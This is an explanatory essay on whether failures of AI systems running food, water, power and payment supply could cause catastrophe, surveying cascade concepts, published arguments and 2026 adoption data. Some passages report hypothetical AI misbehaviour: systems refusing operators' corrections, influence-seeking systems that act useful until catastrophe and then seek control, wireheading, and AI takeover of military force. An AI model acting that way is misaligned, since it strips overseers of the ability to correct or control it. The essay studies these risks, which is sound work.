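# An economy run by AI: what happens if the systems that supply basic goods fail

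## What would it mean for AI to run the economy, and for it to fail?

An *AI-run economy* is one in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems make most of the operating decisions in producing and delivering goods, and people can no longer routinely make those decisions themselves. Operating decisions are everyday ones, such as when to start a pump, how much grain to mill tonight, and which road a lorry takes. People may still own the firms and write the laws, but they could not readily run the mill themselves when the system is down. That inability would matter most for *basic goods*, the things a population needs to survive: food, water, power and heat, medicine, and the transport and payments that deliver them.

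No economy is run by AI today. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which collects the criteria researchers use to classify AI agents (programs that can take actions on their own), reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But some writers expect a gradual move toward an AI-run economy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes firms under pressure to replace workers with faster and cheaper AI, until people gradually become completely reliant on it. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that if industries come to depend wholly on computers, switching the computers off would leave people without food, heating and medication.

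*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) considers a related risk that is easily confused with this one: an economy so closely fitted to the needs of AI systems that it no longer maintains the supply chains humans need to survive. In that scenario the systems still work, but goods stop reaching people because the purchasing power is elsewhere. The failure scenario instead concerns systems that keep people supplied right up until they break down.

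### One loaf of bread

In a hypothetical example, AI runs every step in making a loaf of bread and getting it to a supermarket shelf, though no real loaf has been produced this way.

First, a system on a wheat farm uses soil readings and weather forecasts to choose which variety to sow in autumn, in which field and on which day, and sends out a driverless seed drill. After the harvest, a system at the mill schedules which lots of grain to blend so that the flour bakes evenly, and when to run the rollers. The rollers and the bakery's ovens need electricity, so a system at the grid operator starts from a forecast of demand and continually decides which power stations run and how much power each produces. Engineers call this power dispatch. A routing system then assigns flour to tankers and loaves to vans, and chooses their routes. In the shop, an ordering system estimates the next day's sales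 and orders bread from the bakery. Last, a customer holds a card to a reader, and a fraud-detection system allows or blocks the payment.

For most of the history of bread, people made all of these decisions or did without them. The AI-run version is new in how closely the decisions depend on one another. The shop's order determines how much the bakery bakes, which determines how much flour the tankers carry and how much power the ovens draw, and the drivers' employer must be paid. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's. By that definition, the bakery depends on the mill and the mill depends on the grid. A *cascade* is a failure that spreads from one system to others that depend on it.

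Some systems depend on each other in a loop. Suppose the grid's repair crews get their fuel and spare parts through the routing system, which runs in a data centre powered by the grid. If both fail, each needs the other to restart. This is a *circular dependency*, in which a system can't be repaired or restarted without the service that has failed.

Systems can also fail together without being linked to each other. If the mill, the shop and the bank all rent the same AI model, one bad update can stop all three at once. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier, an update or a flaw. Better barriers between the mill and the bank can stop a cascade, but they don't protect either one from a flaw they share.

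### What AI adds to older automatic control

Automatic control is far older than AI. A mill or a waterworks has programmable controllers, small sturdy computers that start motors and open valves by rules an engineer wrote, such as stopping the conveyor when the bin is full. A conventional autopilot similarly uses fixed formulas to correct any departure from the height and heading the pilot sets.

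A learning system instead gets its rule from training. Its makers feed it past data or let it run through many trials, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs are good. Nobody writes down "order 140 loaves before a bank holiday". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use this difference to separate AI systems, which infer how to produce their outputs, from ordinary software, which follows rules set only by people. The guidelines interpret the EU's AI Act but do not bind the courts. Their examples of AI include two links of the bread chain: fraud detection trained on labelled transactions, and the prediction of energy use from smart meters, weather forecasts and consumers' habits. Software that forecasts a shop's sales for tomorrow by averaging those of past days does not count as AI under the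 guidelines.

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance that the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) issued with seven partner agencies in December 2025, uses the term AI more broadly. It counts even ladder logic, the notation in which engineers write controller rules, as a kind of AI that does not learn. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since the agencies aim their guidance chiefly at machine learning, large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and AI agents, which they say raise more complex safety and security problems. The Commission's narrower usage is more helpful for thinking about failure, for two reasons.

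An engineer can read a fixed rule, see why it misfired and, if necessary, follow it by hand. That may be impossible with a learned model. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions as a cause of longer recovery times. Older controllers also did only one narrow task and left judgement and unusual cases to the shift supervisor. AI takes over the supervisor's role, so it replaces the person who used to step in when the automatic machinery went wrong.

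The older layer need not disappear, though. The agencies want every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control. If the AI failed in a mill built on that advice, the controllers would still work and the rollers would still turn at the press of a button, but nobody in the building would know what to grind, for whom, or when the power would be on.

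The distinction also matters for interpreting the evidence. No AI-run economy exists to observe, so much of the evidence comes from outages in ordinary software and networks. A crashed payment network, for example, can empty a shop even when no AI is involved. Such outages can provide useful evidence about what happens when an automatic service disappears, but not about how often AI itself would fail.

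### How deep the dependence goes

In its most limited role, AI only advises. A shop's system suggests ordering 140 loaves, but the manager knows that the school is closed tomorrow and orders 110. If the system goes down, she orders from memory and gets it slightly wrong. Ticking a box to apply the suggestions automatically can be enough to move from advice to the next level of control, since the European Commission observes that recommendations that take effect automatically have become decisions.

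At a deeper stage, AI operates the system while people can still take over. The AI sends the orders, but the manager has kept her old spreadsheet and uses it from time to time. She is the *fallback*, a second way of doing the job when the main system is down. A fallback can also be automatic, such as a simple average of last month's sales.

At the deepest level, AI operates the system and people no longer can. One cause is *deskilling*, the loss of a human ability through lack of practice once a machine does the task. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause plant staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The firm may also have let the staff go, bought valves without handles, or built a delivery network with too many vans and changes of plan for people to manage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an "irreversible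 entanglement", in which people have lost the skills they would need to take command again.

Engineers have long had scales for how much of a task is automated. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. It adopts a newer scale for AI agents, in which the user's role shrinks from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The paper treats what happens after that as an open question. Switching off an agent that dispatches power to a city starts an outage, whereas switching off one that writes software probably just delays the work.

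These scales describe how people have set up the machine, but depth of dependence also depends on whether people can still do the work themselves. If the system fails, a bakery whose system runs unattended but whose bakers plan a week by hand every quarter is in a better position than one where a clerk approves each order but has never drawn one up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* recognises the clerk's problem and asks how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless. A single step at which nobody can take over is enough to keep bread off the shelf, even if the rest of the chain is less dependent on AI.

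### Five ways to fail

Avižienis and colleagues define a service failure as a departure from correct service, and an outage as the period of incorrect service that follows, including no service at all. They use *shutdown* for a halt that an authorised person orders. That distinction matters little to someone waiting for bread, so from here on *outage* means any period in which a system gives no usable service, whatever the cause. A system may also fail in part and continue in what engineers call a degraded mode, slow or limited but still of some use.

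The simplest failure is a halt. The ordering system crashes, or the bakery loses its connection to the data centre where the model runs, and no orders go out. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an extreme case in which a single AI is in charge of everything, so if it stopped, everything under its control would stop too.

An AI system can also keep running but produce wrong output. It might forecast far too little demand on the coldest night of the year, or send flour tankers to a bakery that has closed. This can happen with no fault in the machinery, because models lose accuracy when conditions change from those in their training data, a process that CISA and ASD's ACSC call drift. A halt is obvious within minutes, but wrong output may go unnoticed for days, and during that time even a skilled miller would not know to take over.

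Somebody may attack the system. The immediate effect is again a halt or wrong output, but recovery is harder, because the operators cannot trust the restored system until they know that the intruder is out. The attacker may be a state. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will threaten to sabotage rivals' most dangerous AI projects, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Disabling a data centre that also plans a country's food deliveries would stop those deliveries too.

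The owner or a government may withdraw an AI system. The system still works, but its customers can't use it because the supplier has gone bankrupt or ended the contract, or because a ministry has ordered it shut off. CISA and ASD's ACSC remind plant operators that foreign vendors are subject to their own governments' laws and may have to obey directions that go against a customer's interests. Engineers can't fix a withdrawal, so the customer has to persuade whoever is responsible to restore access, or find another system.

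Finally, the system may stop following its operators' instructions. Bread may fail to arrive, just as it does when a forecast is wrong, but operators can correct a faulty forecasting system. If the system won't accept corrections, they can only shut it off, which also causes an outage.

The list mixes causes with symptoms, and a single event can fit several categories. It is useful because different failures need different remedies. For example, a spare computer helps if one crashes, but not if the supplier has revoked the licence for every copy of the software.

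### When an outage becomes a catastrophe

Most outages are a nuisance. An outage becomes a catastrophe, in which large numbers of people die from lack of supplies, only if three conditions are met together: it hits many basic goods at once, no adequate fallback exists, and it outlasts the *buffers*, the stocks and reserves that cover need while production is stopped.

If only the mills stop, the failure does not meet the condition of breadth, because people can eat potatoes and rice instead of bread. This is *substitution*, which means replacing all or part of a missing input with another. It works as long as the other foods still reach the shops and the shops can still take money for them.

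A little arithmetic shows how fallback and buffer work together. Let *B* be the stock of flour, counted in days of normal consumption, *f* the share of normal output that the fallback delivers, and *r* the share of normal consumption that people actually eat during the outage. The stock then has to cover only the gap between *r* and *f*, and it lasts

*B* / (*r* − *f*) days.

In an invented example, a stock of flour lasts 10 days with no fallback and no rationing. If millers working by hand reach half of normal output, it lasts 20 days. If the government also cuts rations to three quarters of normal consumption, it lasts 40. If the millers can reach three quarters of normal output as well, the stock stops shrinking, however long the outage lasts. A fallback is therefore adequate when it delivers what people need to stay alive, which may be well below what they are used to.

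The formula is too optimistic because it treats flour in isolation. Millers working by hand still need power for the rollers, fuel to get to work and some way to draw their wages. When power, transport and payments fail along with the milling schedule, *f* falls for flour and every other good at the same time, and the potatoes that might have replaced the bread don't arrive either. So a country could pass a test of each supply separately and still fail when all of them are disrupted at once.

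Whether the conditions could all hold at the same time is an empirical matter, which the questions that follow examine. How widely an outage could reach depends on how much of the supply chain already runs on AI, whether many systems could fail at once, and how far a failure would spread. The long experience of pilots and plant operators with automatic control offers evidence on whether people could take over. Whether the buffers would be enough depends on how long stocks last and how long a restart takes.

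## Who argues that such a failure could be catastrophic, and why?

The fear that people might die because their machines stopped is older than the computer, but only a few writers have turned it into an argument about AI. Most of them give it a few paragraphs in work about another danger. Their arguments differ on what fails first and why nobody can fix it. They write most about how widespread the failure would be and the lack of a fallback. A catastrophe would also require the outage to outlast the stocks, which these writers tend to assume, since almost none of them estimate how long either would last.

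### Forster's Machine

In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, light, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. The engineers who understood the whole design died long ago. They left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only a part. Faults appear in the music, then in the food and the bathwater. People complain to a committee, learn that the apparatus that repairs the Machine also needs repair, and get used to the decline. Eventually the Machine stops, and the people in the cells die.

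Forster's story is not evidence about real economies, but nearly every later version of the argument shares its premises. One system supplies everything, the knowledge needed to repair it is split up so that nobody has all of it, and the repair equipment is part of what breaks (a circular dependency). Forster also noticed that people who can tolerate each small fault may never act on the worsening trend. The collapse in his story does not cause extinction, because a few exiles whom the authorities expelled from the Machine have learned to live without it on the earth's surface. Whether a real failure would leave such survivors depends on how evenly dependence on the system had spread.

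### Industries that can no longer run without computers

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that power generation, transport and food production could once carry on without computers but are losing that ability, so a large infrastructure failure could now end in famine and the collapse of technological civilisation. They add that some facilities, including nuclear plants, stores of spent fuel and dams, become dangerous when nobody maintains them. An outage would then create new hazards as well as cutting off supplies.

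In this version, an attack causes the failure. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a computer virus with enough AI to write convincing emails and adapt itself to many kinds of hardware. The pumps and power stations it disables may run on ordinary software, so the argument supports a claim about dependence on computers in general. It applies to an AI-run economy only if AI deepens that dependence.

Turchin and Denkenberger compare civilisation to a multicellular organism, in which a very small injury can kill every cell. The comparison goes too far, because people, unlike cells in a body, can move, improvise and substitute one food for another. Elsewhere in the paper, Turchin and Denkenberger are more cautious. They think a virus that hit only one kind of target would not cause extinction, and that a global catastrophe would require many viruses at once or one that reached almost every computer.

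They also suggest that people could protect themselves by turning off the most vulnerable systems. But if industries cannot run without computers, as their main premise holds, turning the computers off would cause the outage it was meant to prevent. This protection works only while industries do not yet depend heavily on computers.

### One AI that runs everything

Their other version is set much further in the future, when a single AI has outgrown all its rivals and become, in effect, a world government, which they call a singleton. If it halts, critical infrastructure and its protection against other AIs stop too. Some of its robots, including military drones, might keep operating without supervision.

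Turchin and Denkenberger give several reasons why such a system might halt. As a system becomes more complex, the number of its internal states grows so fast that testing becomes difficult and eventually impossible. An AI that rewrites its own code can add a bug with each new version, and it may lose control of its surroundings while it restarts. A mistake by the first programmers could lie dormant for years. The system might also find a way to give itself its reward without doing any work, or it might finish its task and stop.

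They also cite Alan Turing's proof that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will halt. They conclude that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt, but this overstates the result, because engineers can still prove that a particular program keeps running if they design it with that in mind. The argument from testing is stronger, because it assumes only that the system is too complicated for anyone to check.

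They write that late-stage halting "seems to be a low-probability event". They expect the danger from AI to peak between the first self-improving system and the point when AI gains global power, then fall. They offer no calculation and leave the relative probability of the various risks to future work. They are optimistic partly because a superhuman AI might design its own "safe mode" to recover from most bugs. A less centralised design would also resist bugs better, though they think it would be more prone to wars between AIs. Their judgement covers only the singleton, and they don't estimate how likely failure is in the nearer-term case where many ordinary systems run the food supply.

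### Christiano's correlated automation failure

That nearer case more closely resembles the one the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes in *What failure looks like* (2019). He supposes that AI spreads through the economy over years, until society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together.

He expects it to happen during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The margin for recovery shrinks as dependence deepens, and it would first reach zero during a crisis. The crisis also provides the local shock that starts the failure.

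In the bread chain, the shock might be a flood that closes a port. Customers empty the shelves in a morning, and the shops' ordering systems, which learned from years of ordinary sales, place absurd orders. The mill's scheduler and the haulier's routing system were not trained on such orders, so they begin to make mistakes too. Each failing system pushes the others further outside their training distribution, the range of situations that their training data covered. People then make things worse because they are frightened and the incentives that normally keep them at work have broken down.

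Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand such a failure without AI, unless society had made a large and deliberate effort to depend less on brittle machines. That effort might be very expensive, and the warning that would justify it may never come, because a society good at catching small failures may have no medium-sized ones before a large one.

The first steps are plausible, since machine-learning systems lose accuracy in unfamiliar conditions and a shock to one firm changes conditions for its customers. It is much less clear that a large disturbance would become one that nobody can recover from. Richard Ngo, one of the researchers who commented on the essay, later found it too vague on this point. He could not tell what the failing systems were supposed to be doing, what separated a recoverable shock from an irrecoverable one, or whether AI would need to control the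 armed forces or only basic infrastructure. He lowered his confidence in the scenario as a result. The essay also does not explain why the systems would lack a failsafe that hands control to simpler automation when the inputs look strange. Whether one failure sets off enough others to keep the process going is a question for cascade models.

### From accident to takeover

Christiano also argues, from different premises, that training could produce systems that seek influence. Training tries huge numbers of possible decision rules and keeps those that score well. Some of these rules might tend to expand a system's own influence, and they would score well because a system earns more responsibility by performing well. Such a system gains most by being useful as long as society can still recover from a failure. After that point, it may gain more by controlling whatever follows the catastrophe,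 in which case it stops behaving as intended.

A reader can accept the accident scenario without accepting Christiano's addition to it, which requires AI systems that pursue their own goals. The accident requires only brittle systems that people cannot do without. Christiano considers the addition more important. He writes that the immediate damage might look like any other breakdown of a complex system, but that people would then share the world with powerful influence-seeking systems they probably could not get rid of.

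Readers confused the two claims almost at once. The news site Vox summarised the scenario as society relying on AI, the AI failing, and society then breaking down. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that Christiano's wording encouraged this misreading. Shulman argued that every effective army would be robotic by that stage, so in a conflict with AI even a united humanity would face military force it could not overcome. He thought the essay should have made clear that AI systems end up holding that force.

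Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him and that "lots of obvious destruction" understated the outcome, but he did not think the story should centre on a robot army. He thought failure would probably come before AI could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than by losing a straightforward war. He stood by his scenarios, in which generals' orders are ignored or society collapses completely. Shulman replied that AI ends up controlling the means of coercion either way, and that readers need to understand both the end state and the events leading to it.

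Shulman also doubted that the middle stage of Christiano's story could last. He argued that if AI systems do roughly what people intend, people will immediately use them to build better ones and reverse the damage. If people have already lost the power to reverse it, they will go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano did not answer this point, though he had said earlier in the exchange that he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

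Shulman's objection bears directly on the outage scenario, which requires AI to be good enough to feed everyone for years, long enough for skills and spare equipment to disappear, yet remain liable to fail permanently. If he is right, that period may be short. However, his argument is about the aims of AI systems, and an AI with excellent aims can still lose its data centre in a fire. Good aims would help after such a failure, because any surviving systems could assist with repairs.

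Ngo's first objection to the takeover scenario was that the AI systems with the most influence also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup on the same day, which might be impossible to recover from but is unlikely without close coordination. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that little coordination may be necessary, since many commanders seized power in China's warlord era without any strong pact between them. Ngo thought it depended on how powerful the systems were. Those about as powerful as today's companies would struggle to cause a catastrophe if others opposed them, while those as powerful as countries could do it fairly easily. These arguments don't apply to the accident scenario, because systems that share a flaw can fail together without any plan.

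### The economists' version

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and has taken over all the important decisions. They list five ways in which this could end badly. For the first four, they write down what the AI maximises or how the risk of extinction develops. They give no equation for the fifth, "The TAI Stops Working" (TAI stands for transformative AI), which they describe in three short paragraphs with a stopping date, *t*<sub>stop</sub>.

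The AI might stop because it has altered itself to collect unlimited reward without doing its job, which researchers call wireheading. Or it might calculate that the future has negative value by its own measure and switch itself off. People could not take over, because they would no longer understand the technology and the AI would have replaced their machines with factories and computers that only it could operate. They would have to rebuild with their own muscles and brains, perhaps from a primitive level and amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the shutdown "may or may not be an existential threat", depending on the state of the world when it happens.

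Their general model suggests what the missing equation might contain. In the fully automated economy, output *Y* is

*Y* = *F*(*αK*, *A*(*hN* + *ψχK*)).

The first term in the outer brackets, *αK*, is the physical work that machines can do. The second is the information that directs this work. People supply *hN* of it, their number *N* times their average skill *h*, and computers supply *ψχK*, the efficiency of their algorithms times the amount of computing power. *A* is the general level of technology. Setting the computers' contribution to zero, a step that Growiec and Prettner do not take, leaves

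*Y* = *F*(*αK*, *AhN*).

In the model, physical work and information are complements, which means that more of one cannot fully make up for a lack of the other. A country with many idle robots would therefore produce only as much as human brains could direct. The other terms would probably fall too: *αK* if people cannot operate the machines, *A* if they no longer understand the technology, and *h* through deskilling. Nobody has estimated these losses, so the model cannot be used to tell whether output would stay above what people need to survive.

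Growiec and Prettner calculate how soon extinction would have to come for a society to be better off without the AI. Suppose the AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and society discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, society is better off without the AI if extinction comes within about 85 years of the AI taking over. For a society twice as risk-averse, the period is about 1,186 years. If the AI instead stopped working, these figures would apply only if the stoppage killed everyone. If many people survived and rebuilt, society could accept an earlier stoppage.

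They point out in a footnote that an AI that stopped at the moment of takeover would do no harm. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly think that the more advanced a singleton is, the more dangerous it would be for it to halt. In both accounts, the danger grows the longer people have gone without running things themselves.

### Why nobody could step in

Every version of the argument so far assumes that people would be unable to take over from the AI systems. A separate group of writers defends this assumption by describing *enfeeblement*, a general weakening of human abilities through reliance on AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that if AI does the work, people have little incentive to acquire knowledge or practise skills, and in time they lose their understanding of how civilisation works. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a long series of small decisions to delegate,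 each sensible by itself, that becomes self-reinforcing past some threshold. People may also lose the ability to recognise bad advice from an AI, which would make it especially hard to notice when a system is still running but giving wrong output.

Competition could speed up the shift to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that once AI-managed operations set the pace, everyone else needs more AI to keep up. A bakery that kept its staff able to work without AI would have higher costs than rivals that didn't. Similarly, a country that removed AI from its military would endanger its own security. Everyone might agree that a manual fallback is valuable but still find it too expensive to keep one if their rivals don't.

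In farming, the loss can extend beyond skills. *Expert Assessment* (2025) quotes a specialist in food and water security, who warns that relying heavily on any single technique reduces resilience, which comes from a diversity of crops, methods and tools. It also warns that AI can displace local knowledge that communities and the ecosystems they manage depend on. If so, farmers who lost their AI might have no second method in use and no longer remember the older ones.

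*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises a different concern, that enfeebled people and institutions might mismanage dangerous technologies left by earlier generations. Those technologies would include the nuclear plants and dams on Turchin and Denkenberger's list. To catch a decline early, the paper proposes tracking attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory, social skills and physical health.

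Those measures would reveal little about readiness for an outage, which depends on whether particular people can do particular jobs. A population can be literate and good at arithmetic while nobody in it knows how to balance a power grid by hand, and a generally enfeebled society could still keep the few trained crews that a control room needs. The evidence on whether people can do such jobs comes mostly from aviation and process plants. Most of these writers fear that people will lose control of their affairs while the machines work perfectly well, so an argument about outages also needs a separate explanation of why the machines would fail.

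### Dependence that prevents a way out

In some related arguments, catastrophe happens without the systems breaking down. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe a hypothetical "production web" in *TASRA*, their 2023 taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI. Companies hand their management over to AI and increasingly trade with one another. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the factories so heavily for basic needs that nobody can stop them. The companies keep producing, and gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

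*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar argument about prices. AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as total output rises. Neither account is evidence for a sudden outage, but both show why dependence is dangerous. If people cannot live without the production network, they would not survive its failure, and for the same reason they could not switch it off when it works against them.

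David Manheim's "fragile world hypothesis", published in 2020, is more general still. He suggests that technological progress may tend to produce complex, fragile systems, and that this fragility could be unavoidable rather than a correctable mistake. The argument doesn't depend on AI. If Manheim is right, an economy without AI might come to face the same danger, so only the fragility that AI adds should be attributed to it.

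### The critics

All of these accounts assume that dependence keeps growing until it is too late. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes that assumption. He faults *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people also organise and change course, and that many resist when they feel that something is taking away their freedom. Countries also adopt a technology at different speeds.

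The criticism also applies to outages. If some regions adopt AI slowly, they could still grow and ship food by older methods when systems elsewhere fail, much like the exiles in Forster's story. But people can resist only the uses of AI they notice, and they may protest about lost jobs or surveillance while ignoring the software that schedules a water company's pumps. Jedlička also cites the classic example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. In the same way, a rumour of an outage could lead people to empty the shops, which would strengthen Christiano's point about panic.

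In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that failures may be correlated if essential institutions share the same models or infrastructure, but they ask for a much more complete argument that the result could be a permanent loss for humanity. The harm would also have to spread, attempts to stop it would have to fail, and people would have to fail to survive or recover. Each step needs its own evidence. A financial collapse or a failure of communications does not by itself imply extinction, because populations are dispersed, live in different circumstances and may be able to adapt.

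By that standard, none of the outage arguments establishes that humanity would go extinct, and only some are meant to. A famine that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, even though billions of people would survive to rebuild. Such an outcome is easier to argue for, because no one has to show that recovery would never come. But the argument still needs figures for food stocks, restart times and manual output, which these writers do not give.

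Other writers leave the scenario out. The 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* sorts the ways advanced AI could go very badly into misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian states, and a catch-all "hot mess" of many causes together. It has no separate category for a breakdown of AI-run supplies. The omission is weak evidence that the risk is small, because the essay does not argue against it and the catch-all, which its writer considers the most likely bad outcome, could include it.

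One of the essay's hopeful suggestions is that, if defenders can detect and patch attacks on AI, protecting many different computer systems may partly come down to securing and updating one common AI layer. That would save a great deal of work for small organisations that cannot afford security staff, but sharing a component would also expose them all to the risk of a common-cause failure.

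## How much do food, water, power and payments depend on AI today?

In 2026, the businesses that supply basic goods depend heavily on computers but only lightly on AI. Farmers, grocers, waterworks and grid operators use AI mainly for forecasts and advice, while older software and fixed-rule controllers still run most operations. Card payments rely on AI the most, because machine-learning models already approve or block purchases without anyone checking.

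Official surveys count the firms that use AI, but not the pumps, substations or medicine factories that run on it. Judgements about how much water, power and medicine depend on AI are therefore based on how the equipment works, and are less certain than the judgement about food.

### What the adoption surveys count

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use is higher among larger firms, averaging 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees across the six surveys up to early October (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). After the Bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the question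 to comply with an executive order, the overall share for the two weeks to 1 November was 25.0%.

That rewording seems to have had little effect on the results, unlike an earlier one. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". In September 2025, about 12% of the largest firms said they used it. By February 2026, under a broader question, about 30% did. Some of the increase may be real, but most of it probably comes from the wording. The old question was more relevant to supply because it excluded firms that used AI only to draft emails.

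The newer surveys do show which parts of a firm use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% of firms using AI used it in sales and marketing, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the functions least likely to use it. In two thirds of the firms using AI, it only assisted with tasks that people still did. These figures are approximate because only about 10% of businesses answered the survey, which also excludes farms.

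About 10% of American firms that use AI have replaced an employee's task with it, and about 16% have replaced existing software or equipment, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Replacing software or equipment can matter just as much in an outage as replacing an employee's task. A shop that deletes its old ordering program after buying an AI system has lost an automatic fallback, even if it has kept all its staff.

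The best-known figures on AI agents come from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling means that they had moved beyond trials. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey counts only systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves, which is closer to operating than to advising. But most of this is office work. Across all respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing, the lowest share of any function, as IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* points out.

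Neither survey measures dependence, because neither asks what would happen if the AI stopped working. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, observes that one business may need AI to make what it sells while another has only automated its customer service, yet both would say they use it. A business can also depend on AI without using it. A baker who has never touched AI would answer no, although her customers' banks use it to decide whether their cards work. Counting firms can also mislead because a city can manage without a hundred small food shops more easily than without its one large wholesaler. When Census researchers weighted firms by employment, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%, according to the abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

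Two surveys of small businesses come a little closer to measuring dependence on AI. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that 78% of small firms using AI thought that limiting their access would slow their growth, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Slower growth is much less serious than being unable to operate. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 business owners who had been through its training programme and found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Even the firms that had fully integrated AI may have a good fallback if it fails.

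### Farming

About 17% of the world's farmers use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for farm tasks, according to another McKinsey survey described in *Farmers Are Embracing AI More Than Any Other Tech, McKinsey Says* (Hirtzer, 2026). They use it mainly for planning and management, such as deciding what to buy and when to spray. This use is advisory, because a farmer who lost the AI could go back to an agronomist, a neighbour or last year's plan.

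Farms depend much more on satellite guidance than on AI. An autosteer system compares a tractor's GPS position with a planned line and turns the wheel to correct any difference, which requires no machine learning. In 2023, 70% of large crop farms and 52% of midsize ones in the United States used autosteer, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*. Agriculture Dive, citing the same research, reports that 9% of small farms used it.

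Averages over all farms hide this concentration. In 2023, 27% of US farms used some form of precision technology, from GPS guidance to robotic milking, according to *More than 50% Use Precision Technology in Top Row-Crop States*, on the farming site Farms.com. *Tracking Technology Adoption on Southern Farms* (Mills and Mills, 2025) reports that the share had fallen to 22% by 2025. Farmers had been cutting their spending for several years, which may explain the fall. So dependence does not always grow steadily, although a drop among small farms would do little to reduce the exposure of large ones.

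Autosteer is at the middle depth of dependence, where a machine operates and people can take over, because most drivers can still steer by hand. Some newer equipment makes taking over harder, as became clear during a solar storm in 2024.

### Food distribution

Wholesalers and supermarkets use AI to forecast sales, suggest orders and plan delivery routes. However, only about 14% of American retail businesses used AI in any function in May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all American businesses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Wholesalers were also below the national rate, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026).

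These figures probably understate the share of food whose supply involves AI, since large firms adopt AI sooner and also sell more food. Even so, food supply depends more on ordinary software. A modern warehouse may hold thousands of products whose locations are recorded only in its stock database, and shops send it their orders electronically. AI may make the quantities in those orders more accurate, but a lorry can leave with slightly wrong quantities as long as there is an order. AI therefore mostly advises in this sector, though in some large chains it places orders that nobody reviews.

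### Water and electricity

A water treatment plant filters and disinfects water, then pumps it to customers. Programmable controllers start the pumps and dose the chlorine, and a supervisory system shows the readings to operators, who can change the settings. Utilities that have added AI usually use it to spot leaks, forecast demand and suggest the cheapest hours for pumping. Its role so far is only advisory, so if the model stops, the controllers keep to their settings and an operator chooses new ones. However, a plant that runs unattended at night needs an operator who can get there in time.

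Electricity depends more completely on automation, and did long before AI. When a line has a fault, protective relays disconnect it within a fraction of a second, faster than any person could react. Other automatic controls adjust power stations every few seconds to keep supply equal to demand. Engineers wrote the rules for both. The software that picks the cheapest mix of power stations is also conventional, because it solves an optimisation problem whose equations people wrote.

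Operators use AI to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and this software uses those forecasts. Bad forecasts are an old problem, and operators keep spare generating capacity ready for them. If the AI failed, they could also use a simpler forecast, but they would need to hold more spare capacity. The forecasts matter more as wind and solar supply more of the power, but people in control rooms still make the decisions.

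### Medicine

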